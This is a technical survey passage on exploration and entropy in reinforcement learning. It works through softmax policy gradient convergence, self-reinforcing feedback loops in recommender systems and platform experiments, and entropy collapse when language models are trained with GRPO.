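For rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, α = 0.1 gives the options probabilities of 73% and 27%. At α = 0.01, the better option gets more than 99.99%. A bonus strong enough to keep the weaker option in regular use therefore permanently lowers the average reward, as epsilon-greedy does.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, studied how fast a policy reaches this optimum. Their learner has a score for each option, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and raises or lowers each score in proportion to

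π(a) · (r(a) − average reward)

The learner is assumed to be able to calculate this expression exactly, so its updates involve no randomness. It still reinforces its early leanings, because an option with a low probability gets only small updates.

In one experiment, a policy chose among three options with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it was close to optimal after 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, the second option's score at first rose more than four times as fast as the best option's. The policy moved towards the second option and took over 7,000 steps to move away from it.

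Mei and colleagues prove that without an entropy bonus, the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. With the bonus, the policy approaches its optimum exponentially fast, because no option's probability falls to zero and every score keeps receiving useful updates. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the exponential result to some problems with continuous states and actions.

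But the bonus shifts the optimum away from the policy with the highest reward. Mei and colleagues suggest training with the bonus first and then switching it off, or reducing it gradually. In their analysis, the time allowed for the first stage grows as e^(1/α), where α is the strength of the bonus, so a weak bonus may need a very long time to work.

An entropy bonus also doesn't depend on how much the learner knows. It pushes probability towards an option that has failed 10,000 times just as it does towards one that has failed once. Mei and colleagues therefore regard the bonus mainly as an aid to optimisation and say it doesn't satisfactorily solve the exploration problem.

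### Policies that commit too early

In practice, a learner doesn't know the rewards of options it hasn't picked. It samples an option from its policy, sees one reward and updates the scores. The plain method, softmax policy gradient, changes the score of the sampled option by

η · (1 − π(a)) · r(a)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. As π(a) approaches 1, the steps shrink. A faster method, natural policy gradient, changes the score by η · r(a)/π(a), so the steps don't shrink when the policy is nearly certain. If all rewards are positive, any option the learner samples becomes more likely, including a bad one.

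Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested the natural method with two options that paid 1 and 0. They added 1 to both rewards, so that even the worse option reinforced itself. Of three learning rates, the smallest left 5% of runs on the worse option, the middle one 14% and the largest 22%.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, explain the difference by asking what would happen if the learner kept sampling the same wrong option. Suppose that from round 2 onwards, the combined probability of all other options is 1/t. The chance of never sampling any of them is

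1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … = 0

so the learner is certain to try something else eventually. If the combined probability is 1/t², the chance is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2

and the learner may stay with the wrong option for ever. Under plain softmax policy gradient, the other options' probability falls about as 1/t, and under the natural method it falls exponentially.

Mei and colleagues prove that this creates a trade-off for a broad class of methods that have no outside information about which option is best. Such a method can either be certain to find the best option or have a chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both. Their proof assumes rewards without noise. They argue that the trade-off explains why popular methods based on the natural gradient, such as PPO, give different results from different random starts. That explanation is less certain, because practical versions usually compare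 each reward with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the learner gets stuck.

A baseline is a number the learner subtracts from each reward before the update. Chung and colleagues show its effect with three options that pay 1, 0.7 and 0. If the baseline is below 0.7, sampling the second option makes it more likely. If the baseline is between 0.7 and 1, only the best option becomes more likely when sampled, and every update moves the policy towards it.

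The baseline that minimises noise in the updates can be below 0.7, and the natural method can then provably settle on the wrong option. A higher baseline makes the updates noisier but guarantees that the method settles on the best option. Designers don't know the rewards in advance, so they often use the policy's current average reward as the baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Optimization* (2023) finds that this can also ensure that the natural method reaches the best policy.

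Another solution is to sample every option with some minimum probability and divide each update by the probability of the option chosen, as in the patrol example. Chung and colleagues prove that this works with any bounded baseline if the minimum falls more slowly than 1/√t. This requires far more exploration than a minimum of 1/t: at round 10,000, 1/√t is 1% and 1/t is 0.01%.

Designers can also use randomness between runs. Mei and colleagues recommend running several fast learners in parallel and keeping the best. If 22% of independent runs get stuck, all the runs in a group of five will get stuck only about once in 2,000 groups.

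*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the plain method reaches the best option with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided that no two options have the same average reward. Earlier proofs required small rates.

But the proof doesn't establish how long this takes. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) guarantees that regret grows only slowly with the number of rounds if the learning rate is small enough. For three options with average rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and a million rounds, the rate must be about 0.000006 or less to meet the paper's condition. This condition may be stricter than necessary, but the paper also reports that in a closely related continuous-time model, regret can grow in proportion to the run's length, even over a long run, when the rate is well above the square of the smallest gap in average reward.

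### When success changes the audience

An ordinary bandit responds in the same way however often the learner plays each option. On a real platform, successful content can attract more people who like that kind of content. Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2018), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, model a platform that can't see what each new user prefers. The probability that a user prefers option a is proportional to

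(S(a) + θ(a))^β

where S(a) is the option's number of past successes, θ(a) is its initial popularity and β is the strength of the effect. If the platform shows an option that the user doesn't prefer, it earns nothing.

UCB fails in this model for every β above 0. The best option has a positive probability of never succeeding, so regret grows in proportion to T. This happens because UCB tries an unsuccessful option only about log t times in t rounds. Meanwhile, the other options' successes attract users with other tastes, so each new try is less likely than the last to reach a user who likes the best option. The expected number of future tries that reach such a user is finite and may be small.

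More randomness doesn't solve the problem. Shah and colleagues also analyse a platform that picks options at random for a fixed period, then commits to the one with the most successes. During the random period, successes accumulate much like balls in an urn, and the wrong option can win over most of the audience by luck. If β is above 1, regret again grows in proportion to T, however long the random period lasts. At β = 1, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.3 and equal initial popularity of 1, regret grows at least as fast as T^0.375.

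The alternative, balanced exploration, always shows the option with the fewest successes so far, using randomness only to break ties. It continues until every option has slightly more than log T successes, then commits to the option that needed the fewest plays to reach that number. This keeps the successes nearly equal, so no group of users dominates before the platform has identified the best option.

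At β = 1, regret under balanced exploration grows slightly faster than (log T)², and Shah and colleagues prove that no method can achieve slower growth than (log T)² on all such problems. Some extra regret is unavoidable because successes during exploration attract users who prefer the weaker options, and these users keep arriving after the platform has found the best option.

In simulations of up to 30,000 rounds with success rates of 0.5 and 0.3, random exploration followed by commitment did about as badly as UCB. Balanced exploration did better and wasn't very sensitive to its settings. A refined version, which drops weak options early, has a slightly better theoretical guarantee, but its results depended heavily on how the researchers set its confidence bounds.

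## Does exploration stop recommendations from narrowing?

In Shah and colleagues' model, success changes which users arrive, but each user's taste stays the same. On a real platform, recommendations may also change taste, so a person who keeps seeing cooking videos may come to like cooking more. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modelled this effect in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* and compared how quickly different recommenders push one user's interests to extremes.

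### Interests that grow with exposure

In the model, a number μ describes the user's interest in an item, which can be a single video or a whole category. In the simulations, a user who sees the item clicks on it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

A click raises the interest μ by a small amount δ, and a showing without a click lowers it by δ. At μ = 0, the user clicks half the time, so μ doesn't change on average. At μ = 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so each showing raises μ by an average of 0.73δ − 0.27δ = 0.46δ. At μ = −1, each showing lowers μ by the same amount on average. Zero is therefore an unstable resting point, like the even split in the urn with squared weights.

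Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. Under weak degeneracy, the distance eventually exceeds any limit but may shrink again afterward, like the gap between heads and tails in an endless series of coin tosses. Under strong degeneracy, the distance eventually exceeds any limit and stays above it.

They prove two theorems about an item that the system never stops showing. In the first, they assume a level of interest above which the next showing always has some chance of raising the interest, and below which it always has some chance of lowering it. Given a technical continuity condition, the interest is then weakly degenerate with probability 1. The assumption about chances is mild enough to cover even interests that clicks tend to pull back towards zero, because a rare run of changes in the same direction eventually carries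 them past any limit.

The second theorem also assumes that the size of each step is bounded and that, at extreme levels of interest, the average step points outwards and exceeds some fixed minimum. The interest then goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1. In the click model, the user then ends up clicking on the item almost every time or almost never.

### Which recommenders narrow fastest?

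Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items. The recommender showed 5 items per step for 5,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over 30 runs. Initial interests lay between −1 and 1, and each item had its own δ between −0.01 and 0.01. The speed of degeneration was the distance between the user's current and initial interests, divided by the number of steps. From fastest to slowest, the order was:

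1. The optimal oracle, which knows every δ and always shows the five items with the highest.
2. The oracle, which knows the user's current interests and shows the five strongest.
3. Thompson sampling, which learns from clicks.
4. UCB, which also learns from clicks but tries every item it hasn't shown yet first.
5. Random choice, which shows any five items.

Under every rule except random choice, the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

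Random choice also let interests degenerate, because each showing pushes the interest away from zero however the system picked the item. But the process was much slower. Over 5,000 steps, an item with a δ of 0.01 can gain up to 50 points if it appears in every step. Under random choice it appears about 250 times and can gain at most about 2.5 points.

Under the paper's own update rule, interest diverges for only half of the simulated items. The other half have a negative δ, so a click makes the user less interested and the interest tends back towards zero. The paper's statement that interest in every item diverges therefore can't be right.

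When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the oracle's scores, degeneration sped up. Without noise, the oracle keeps showing the items that the user liked most at the start, and some of these may have a small δ. Noise occasionally brings up other items, including some that reinforce themselves faster, and these then rise to the top. When they increased the noise further, degeneration slowed because the choices became closer to random.

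The exploration worked by the standards of an ordinary bandit, because it found the items that earn the most clicks in the long run. The optimal oracle maximises both long-run clicks and the speed of degeneration. So if exposure creates interest, a recommender that is better at finding what users will click on can narrow their interests faster.

### Would a growing supply of items help?

A system can keep interest in an item from running away by limiting how often it shows the item. It can't do this indefinitely with a fixed pool, because it has to fill five places in every step. The average number of showings per item stays bounded only if the pool grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. If five new items arrive in every step, the system could in principle show each item only once.

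Jiang and colleagues tested pools that grew from 100 items over 10,000 steps. In one version the pool grew with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 600 items. In another it grew in proportion to the number of steps, reaching about 50,000. Both oracles pushed interests to extremes in every version because they largely ignored the new items. Thompson sampling stopped pushing interests to extremes only with the faster growth, while UCB and random choice practically stopped even with the slower growth.

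These results cover only the first 10,000 steps. Under random choice with the slower growth, an item from the original pool appears about 128 times in those steps, and the count keeps rising with the square root of time. With the faster growth, it appears about 6 times in 10,000 steps and 11 times in a million. The count still has no fixed limit, but the interest would move too slowly to matter.

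A large pool can delay degeneration even if it doesn't grow. With 10,000 items and 5 places per step, UCB needs 2,000 steps to show everything once, and its degeneration still hadn't sped up after 5,000. The two oracles, however, degenerated faster in larger pools, which contain more items with a high δ.

Real platforms receive new videos constantly, but the number of topics grows much more slowly. For instance, *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) sorts a large platform's videos into 761 topic clusters. If users develop interests in topics, new cooking videos won't stop recommendations from narrowing for someone whose interest in cooking as a whole keeps growing.

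### Noise and forgetting

Users also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) added two kinds of randomness to Jiang and colleagues' model. In their version, every item reinforces itself, with a δ drawn between 0 and 0.01 at each step.

The first kind is noise, a random number between −w and w that the model adds to the user's interest before each response. At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time without noise, 65% with w = 3 and 55% with w = 10. The rate stays above half, so the interest still grows, but more slowly. Khritankov and Pilkevich prove that this noise never stops the loop, however large w is, as long as the system eventually settles on a fixed set of items. In their simulations of 2,000 steps with Thompson sampling, interests grew at all six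 noise levels they tried, from 0 to 10.

The second kind is a reset. With probability q per step, the user loses interest in an item, perhaps because they have had enough of it or because something outside the platform has replaced it. The interest returns to a fresh starting value, or partly returns and keeps a fraction s of what had built up. The average interest then stays below

E[δ] · (1/((1 − s)q) − 1)

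where E[δ] is the average step, here 0.005. The formula comes from a simple balance. Suppose the user clicks every time and a reset brings the interest back to a value that averages zero. If M is the long-run average interest, then

M = (1 − q)(M + δ)

which gives M = δ(1/q − 1). For partial resets, (1 − s)q takes the place of q.

| Probability of a reset per step | Limit with full resets | Limit if half the interest remains |
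|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Noise changes single responses, and over many responses the changes largely cancel out. A reset removes accumulated interest, and it removes more when more has accumulated. The average loss per step therefore rises with the interest, while the gain never exceeds δ, so the two eventually balance. Resets produce this balance even with a fixed pool of items, where interest always runs away in Jiang and colleagues' model without resets.

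The limit follows from the same assumption of a fixed set of items. In simulations, it also held for epsilon-greedy and random choice, which never settle on a fixed set. But the limit can be too high to help. With one full reset per 1,000 steps, it is 5, and a user with an interest of 5 clicks 99% of the time. Khritankov and Pilkevich leave estimating q from real behaviour to later work. Designers can't simply raise q, because resets happen in the user and aren't part of the randomness in the system's choices.

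### Two loops that look alike

Two kinds of loop can narrow a feed. In an estimate loop, the user's taste is fixed, but the system estimates it wrongly and recommends too few other kinds of video to correct the error. In a preference loop, the recommendations change the user's taste. In both cases, the platform's records show the user watching fewer and fewer kinds of video.

Suppose a user starts with an interest of 0.5 in chess and 0 in cooking, and the system shows only cooking. If tastes are fixed, showing a few dozen chess videos is enough to reveal the mistake, because the user clicks on 62% of them and on only 50% of the cooking videos. If instead clicks change taste, and a lucky run of cooking clicks has raised that interest to 3, the same test finds that the user clicks on 95% of cooking videos and 62% of chess videos. Exploration then has no error to correct, because the system's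 estimate accurately describes a preference it helped to create. Exploration can still slow the loop by showing a wider mix of videos.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated a pure estimate loop. Each of 100 users had fixed tastes and chose one item per step, based on those tastes and the item's place in the recommended list. The simulation compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one based on how much each user would enjoy each item.

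They used the Jaccard index to measure how similar users' choices became. For two users, the index is the number of items both chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. If each has chosen 10 items and 4 are the same, the index is 4/16, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should end up with some of the same items, so they used the ideal recommender's index as the baseline, not zero.

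When the researchers trained each system only once, users' choices became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained the systems at every step on all the data so far, every system except the random one made users' choices more similar than the ideal. This excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed the items. Users who enjoyed the items less generally made choices more like those of their nearest neighbour.

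The cause is algorithmic confounding, which means training a recommender on behaviour that its own earlier recommendations influenced. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for simulating recommenders' effects on society, uses the experiment as a case study.

Because tastes are fixed in this simulation, better use of the data can correct the error. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted the observations to offset the influence of past recommendations, much as in the patrol example. This increased enjoyment and reduced the excess similarity. The random recommender also avoids the excess similarity, but only because it uses no information about its users.

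### What an ordinary A/B test misses

On live platforms, engineers usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the new system and others, the control group, to the old one. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, explain why this method misses much of the benefit of exploration. If users in the test group help to discover a good new video, the control group soon gets it too, because both groups draw on the same collection. Both groups therefore benefit from the discovery, although only the test group had to watch the extra videos of uncertain quality. As a result, ordinary tests of exploration often find no effect on engagement, or a loss.

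Su and colleagues split the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might see only videos from a random 5% of the collection, while a control group of the same size sees only videos from a different 5%. All videos from one creator go to the same group. The shares of users and videos have to match, because 5% of users exploring the whole collection would barely change which videos become known.

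The experiment was part of a three-month study on one of the largest short-video platforms, which has billions of users. The control group's recommender had no deliberate exploration. The other recommender reserved places for videos that were new or had received few positive responses. It chose videos similar to what the user had already watched, so its exploration was far from uniformly random.

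The main measure was the discoverable corpus, the number of videos that receive more than a given number of positive responses after the system stops giving them extra exposure. Including the exploration period would inflate the count, since any video collects more responses while the system is promoting it.

| Positive responses after exploration | Period | Increase in the number of videos |
|---|---|---|
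| more than 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| more than 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| more than 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| more than 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| more than 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The gains among the most popular videos suggest that exploration found future hits as well as giving minor videos a brief audience. The difference between the groups also widened over time, because creators in the exploration group later made more videos that succeeded. This is another self-reinforcing loop, in which early exposure encourages more production.

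### From more videos to satisfied users

Su and colleagues tested whether a larger discoverable corpus makes users happier by shrinking the corpus in a separate experiment. For four weeks, they hid a random share of all videos from each user in one group. They retrieved extra candidates so that the ranking stage had as many videos to choose from as before. They measured how many people per day used the platform and were satisfied with it, with satisfaction estimated by a model that predicts survey answers.

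That number fell roughly linearly as more videos went missing, and the loss grew over the four weeks. Su and colleagues infer that enlarging the corpus through exploration should raise satisfaction, though they expect the benefit to level off once the corpus is large enough. The inference is plausible but indirect, because losing videos at random may matter more than gaining previously obscure ones.

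A third experiment tested the estimate loop more directly. Normally, data from both groups of an A/B test train the same model. Su and colleagues instead trained one model only on records from a recommender that explored with Thompson sampling, and another only on records from one that didn't. They then used both models in the same system, with exploration turned off. The model trained on exploration data made less uncertain predictions and led to higher user satisfaction, and its advantage kept growing over three months. The difference must come from the data, since neither group of users was seeing exploratory recommendations by then.

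Finally, they tested a form of Thompson sampling called a neural linear bandit in the platform's ranking system. For each video, the system predicts how likely the user is to finish it and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Predictions for new and less popular videos tend to be more uncertain, so their randomly drawn scores vary more and these videos sometimes reach the top.

In a six-week trial, positive responses to new videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on the age of the videos, and the number of satisfied daily users increased. Users also responded positively to 1.25% more topics. In a test that split both users and videos into groups, the number of videos that reached 100 responses grew by 5.3%, and the number that reached 1,000 grew by 5.7%.

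Splitting the videos itself makes recommendations worse. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect at Snap by giving all groups the same recommender and varying only how many creators' videos they could see. With 10% of viewers in each group, cutting the share of creators from 70% to 10% reduced viewing time for exploratory content by 12.3% and completed stories by 19.0%. The effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large. With fewer videos to choose from, the best match for each viewer is worse. The paper's model predicts that if a few videos are far better matches than the rest, this loss depends on the share of videos removed and doesn't shrink as the platform grows.

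This doesn't invalidate Su and colleagues' comparison, because both groups had equally reduced collections. But it weakens their argument that matching the shares of users and videos makes the experiment equivalent to a full launch. The gains could be larger or smaller when all users can see all videos.

### Exploring beyond the system's own records

Exploration can still be narrow if a system learns where to explore from its own records. Wang, Ma and colleagues criticize the bandit recommenders in use on a platform with billions of users for learning from moves between topics that the existing system has produced. They instead gave a language model two topics from a user's recent history and asked it for a new one. An ordinary recommender then chose videos within that topic.

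The loop could also enter through the language model's training examples. When the researchers picked these at random from the platform's records, a few topics dominated the model's suggestions. When they used ten examples for every topic, no topic dominated. In live trials, the system suggested more unfamiliar topics than the platform's existing recommenders, and more people used the platform and spent longer on it.

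Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, tried to make such suggestions more relevant. Training on more examples from user histories didn't make the suggestions more novel, and the model repeated its training data 40% of the time. After 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning from user reactions, the share of suggestions in the required format fell from over 99% to 2%, and the model kept proposing popular terms such as "cat" and "toys".

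Their solution uses one model to generate five times as many suggestions as before at a high temperature, and a second model, trained on how users reacted to earlier suggestions, to pick the best. In the live trial, users responded more positively and widened their interests further than with the first model alone, although the recommendations were slightly less novel.

### Small gains and short-term costs

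Other recent trials report small effects. In an experiment of over 30 days described in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), suggestions from a language model increased the number of topics users engaged with by 0.04% and the number of users with several lasting topics by 0.03%. Such differences can be statistically significant on a platform of that size, but they are far too small to show that exploration has broken a strong loop.

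*NEXT* (2026) reports a larger gain and no visible short-term drawback. Over several weeks on a short-video platform with about 100 million users, a model that reasons about which videos could follow each other increased viewing time by 0.53% and the number of different videos each user saw by 0.51%. But people who watch longer normally see more videos, and both figures rose by about the same amount, so the trial gives little evidence that feeds became more varied.

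More variety can also shorten visits. In a 2026 user study with 1,000 popular short videos on *WatchLens*, a platform for running such experiments, people watched for longer when each video led to similar ones than when it led to different ones. With the more varied recommendations, they returned to the main feed more often but were about as likely to leave the platform altogether. The study measured single sessions, so it couldn't detect the slower benefits that Su and colleagues describe.

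The downside of exploration also depends on which items receive it. Wang, Jiao and colleagues at Google (2025) point out in *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* that giving every new video the same exposure wastes much of it. Some videos would succeed anyway, some will fail even with the extra exposure, and others need slightly more than an equal share. Their system predicts how much exposure each video needs, but still gives some to unpromising videos in case the prediction is wrong.

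### Do real feeds narrow as the models predict?

The simulations assume that feeds narrow as people use them, and an audit with simulated users supports this. *PersonaAct* (2026) tested the Chinese video site Bilibili using software agents with different personas on new accounts. After 800 interactions, the variety of recommended content had fallen by 20% for one persona and 40% for another. Some of this fall would be expected from accurate learning, because a system that knows nothing about a new user has to start with a broad mix. An audit with simulated users also can't show whether human tastes would have changed.

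Data from real users are less clear. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) compares how many content categories users covered over seven days. The proportion with unusually narrow coverage stayed stable among people who watched at least three videos a day and rose among those who watched fewer. If each video shown strengthened the loop, the heavier users should have narrowed more. But a week is short, and people who watch more videos come across more categories anyway.

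A narrower feed doesn't always narrow what people view. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) reports a large randomised experiment that compared content chosen by an algorithm with content shared by friends. The algorithm's content was less novel, but people engaged with it so much more that the content they engaged with was more novel overall. Because the experiment compared the algorithm with friends' choices, it doesn't show what a recommender with more exploration would have achieved.

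### One boosted video

The clearest evidence that a live system can hold a wrong estimate comes from a campaign unrelated to exploration. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce nighttime use by raising the scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It did this for a random 10% of users, only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until one such video had appeared in the user's feed.

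Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that the campaign had the opposite effect. About 18% of users in the boosted group received a sleep video, compared with 2% of the others. During the campaign week, the boosted group as a whole used the app 2.2% more than the control group, and 14.8% more at night. Overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks. The boost changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a user's daily feed.

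Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. They argue that the system's estimate of some users' interest in celebrity videos was too low, so it rarely showed them any. Ordinary use produced too little evidence to change the estimate, a state they call an inaction zone, but one boosted video produced enough. Over the following eight weeks, the feeds also changed well beyond celebrity content, with games, anime and sport gaining share and books, cars and news losing it. Categories that celebrity fans had often seen before the campaign tended to gain the most.

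The evidence fits an estimate loop but doesn't exclude a change in the users. In almost every category, people became more likely to watch what the system recommended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching within categories, and they note that live-stream use, which depends on a different recommendation system, didn't change. They can't fully rule out that the celebrities made people more attached to the platform. A shift towards night-time viewing could also have changed the mix of categories, if people prefer games at night and news in the morning.

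Another test of the explanation gives weaker evidence. If the system was correcting its estimates, the effect should be largest for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system had most to learn about them. The share of celebrity videos rose most in the two groups just below the top fifth, by 1.1% and 1.7%, but these differences are within the margin of error.

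Whichever loop was operating, the new feeds weren't clearly more varied. They moved towards entertainment and away from books and news. Luo and colleagues didn't measure whether users were better off, and night-time use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after a campaign to get people to sleep.

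## Why does reinforcement learning make a language model less random?

Like a recommender, a language model can learn in a loop when it is trained on scores for its own answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers questions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. The program might compare a final number with the known solution or run tests on code. The updated model then writes the next answers, so its current tendencies determine which answers it can learn from. Its entropy usually falls during training, and in many runs it collapses early.

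### How GRPO works

A widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One round works as follows:

1. The model samples a group of answers to each question, typically 8 or 16.
2. The program scores each answer, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the group's average.
4. An update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.
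5. A rule called clipping stops the update from changing any token's probability too much.

The formula for the advantage is

A = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 6 of 8 answers are correct, the average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If only 2 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 8 answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

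Clipping matters because developers often make several updates from the same batch of answers to save computing time. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that wrote the answers. GRPO therefore tracks a ratio for each token:

r = token's probability now / token's probability when the model sampled it

The usual limits on r are 0.8 and 1.2. A token in a good answer gets no further push once r is above 1.2, and a token in a bad answer gets none once r is below 0.8.

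### Common answers get more practice

Suppose a model solves a quadratic equation correctly by factoring 60% of the time, solves it correctly with the quadratic formula 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 20%. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, the average reward is 0.8, so a correct answer by either method has an advantage of 0.2 before dividing by the standard deviation. But factoring is rewarded three times as often because the model samples it three times as often.

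Under the softmax update that Mei and colleagues studied, the scores of the three outcomes change on average in proportion to:

- factoring: 0.6 × 0.2 = +0.12
- quadratic formula: 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.04
- wrong answer: 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16

The model gets better at the problem, but the gap in probability between the two correct methods also widens. If training followed these averages exactly, by the time accuracy reached 99%, factoring would have a probability of about 90% and the quadratic formula only about 9%, even though it works just as well.

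### How one update changes entropy

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive the effect of a single update on entropy at one position in the text. Let p(i) be the probability of token i, and let k be the token the model sampled. The update changes the scores by

- α(1 − p(k)) for the sampled token
- −α · p(i) for every other token i

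Here α is the learning rate times the advantage times the ratio r. It is positive when the answer did better than average and negative when it did worse.

The next step is to find out what a change in one score does to entropy. Raising the score of token i by a small amount ε raises its probability by ε · p(i)(1 − p(i)) and lowers every other probability p(j) by ε · p(i)p(j). Putting these changes into the entropy formula gives a change of −ε · S(i), where

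S(i) = p(i) · (H + log p(i))

The quantity −log p(i) measures how surprising token i is, and the entropy H is the average surprise. S(i) is therefore positive for tokens that are less surprising than average, and raising the score of such a token lowers entropy.

Adding up the effects of all the score changes gives

ΔH ≈ −α · (S(k) − Σ p(i)S(i))

The sum on the right is the average of S over the tokens the model might sample. Rewarding a token lowers entropy if its S is above this average and raises entropy if its S is below.

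Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.80 and the average of S is 0.17.

| Token's probability | S | Entropy change if rewarded | Entropy change if penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.31 | −0.14 × step size | +0.14 × step size |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | +0.33 × step size | −0.33 × step size |
| 0.1 | −0.15 | +0.32 × step size | −0.32 × step size |

With a step size of 0.1, rewarding the common token should lower entropy by 0.014. An exact calculation gives the same drop, with the token's probability rising from 0.70 to 0.71 and entropy falling from 0.802 to 0.788.

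Rewarding either of the rarer tokens has a larger effect, but the model samples them less often. If every sampled token earned the same reward, the average change would be

0.7 × (−0.14) + 0.2 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 0.32 ≈ 0

Wang and colleagues prove that this average is zero for any set of probabilities, ignoring effects proportional to the square of the step size. (Estimation noise can still reduce entropy through those smaller effects.) So sampling likely tokens more often isn't enough to explain entropy collapse. Likely tokens must also tend to have higher advantages. In the quadratic example, likely tokens did, because the wrong answers were among the less likely options.

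### Why rewards favour likely tokens

The average change in entropy over the model's own samples is

average ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(A, S)

where η is the learning rate. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages at the same time.

Suppose answers that continue with the 0.7 token are correct 80% of the time, and answers that continue with either of the others are correct 40% of the time. The average reward is 0.68, so the advantages, again before dividing by the standard deviation, are +0.12 for the common token and −0.28 for the others. Entropy then falls on average by about 0.039 times the learning rate per update. If the success rates were swapped, it would rise by the same amount.

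Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, had earlier reached an equivalent result. Their formula for the ordinary policy gradient is

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π, π · A)

and it gives the same number as the one above whenever the average advantage is zero. They tested it in a GRPO run on the model Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole answer as one option. The covariance and the rate at which entropy fell followed similar curves. The covariance was large at first and then shrank, but it stayed positive, so entropy kept falling.

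A language model's most likely answers are often right because it has learned a great deal from ordinary text before reinforcement learning starts. Cui and colleagues found a higher covariance on easy questions than on hard ones, where the model's confidence is a weaker guide to whether it is correct. Wang and colleagues observe that models tend to earn rewards with "safe" answers, while unusual attempts fail more often. A model can therefore lose its randomness faster on a task if its most likely answers are usually right from the start.

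These derivations treat each position in the text as if it had its own scores. In a real model, all positions share parameters, so an update for one token also affects others. Wang and colleagues therefore checked the predictions by switching off some of the updates during training. Entropy fell when they kept only the updates for rewarded tokens with S above zero, and rose when they kept only those with S below zero. For penalised tokens, the results were reversed.

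The overall fall comes from a small imbalance between much larger effects. Cui and colleagues calculated how much each token contributed to the covariance in the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B. The average was only 0.003. The half of the tokens with the highest values averaged 0.152, so the other half must have averaged about −0.146, which nearly cancels it. A few tokens had extreme values: the top 0.02% averaged 5.65. (Two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, target such tokens.)

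*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes the same imbalance over a longer period. Entropy-lowering updates consistently outweigh entropy-raising ones, and the difference shrinks towards zero as entropy levels off.

### A law that links entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes as entropy falls. They trained 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and coding problems, without an entropy bonus or any similar control. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families.

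On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy took place in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%, so entropy and accuracy changed little in the last two thirds of training.

In every run, a simple curve described the relationship closely:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on test questions, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. Three training algorithms produced the same curve for the same model.

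When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1, so the curve predicts a ceiling of

R = b − a

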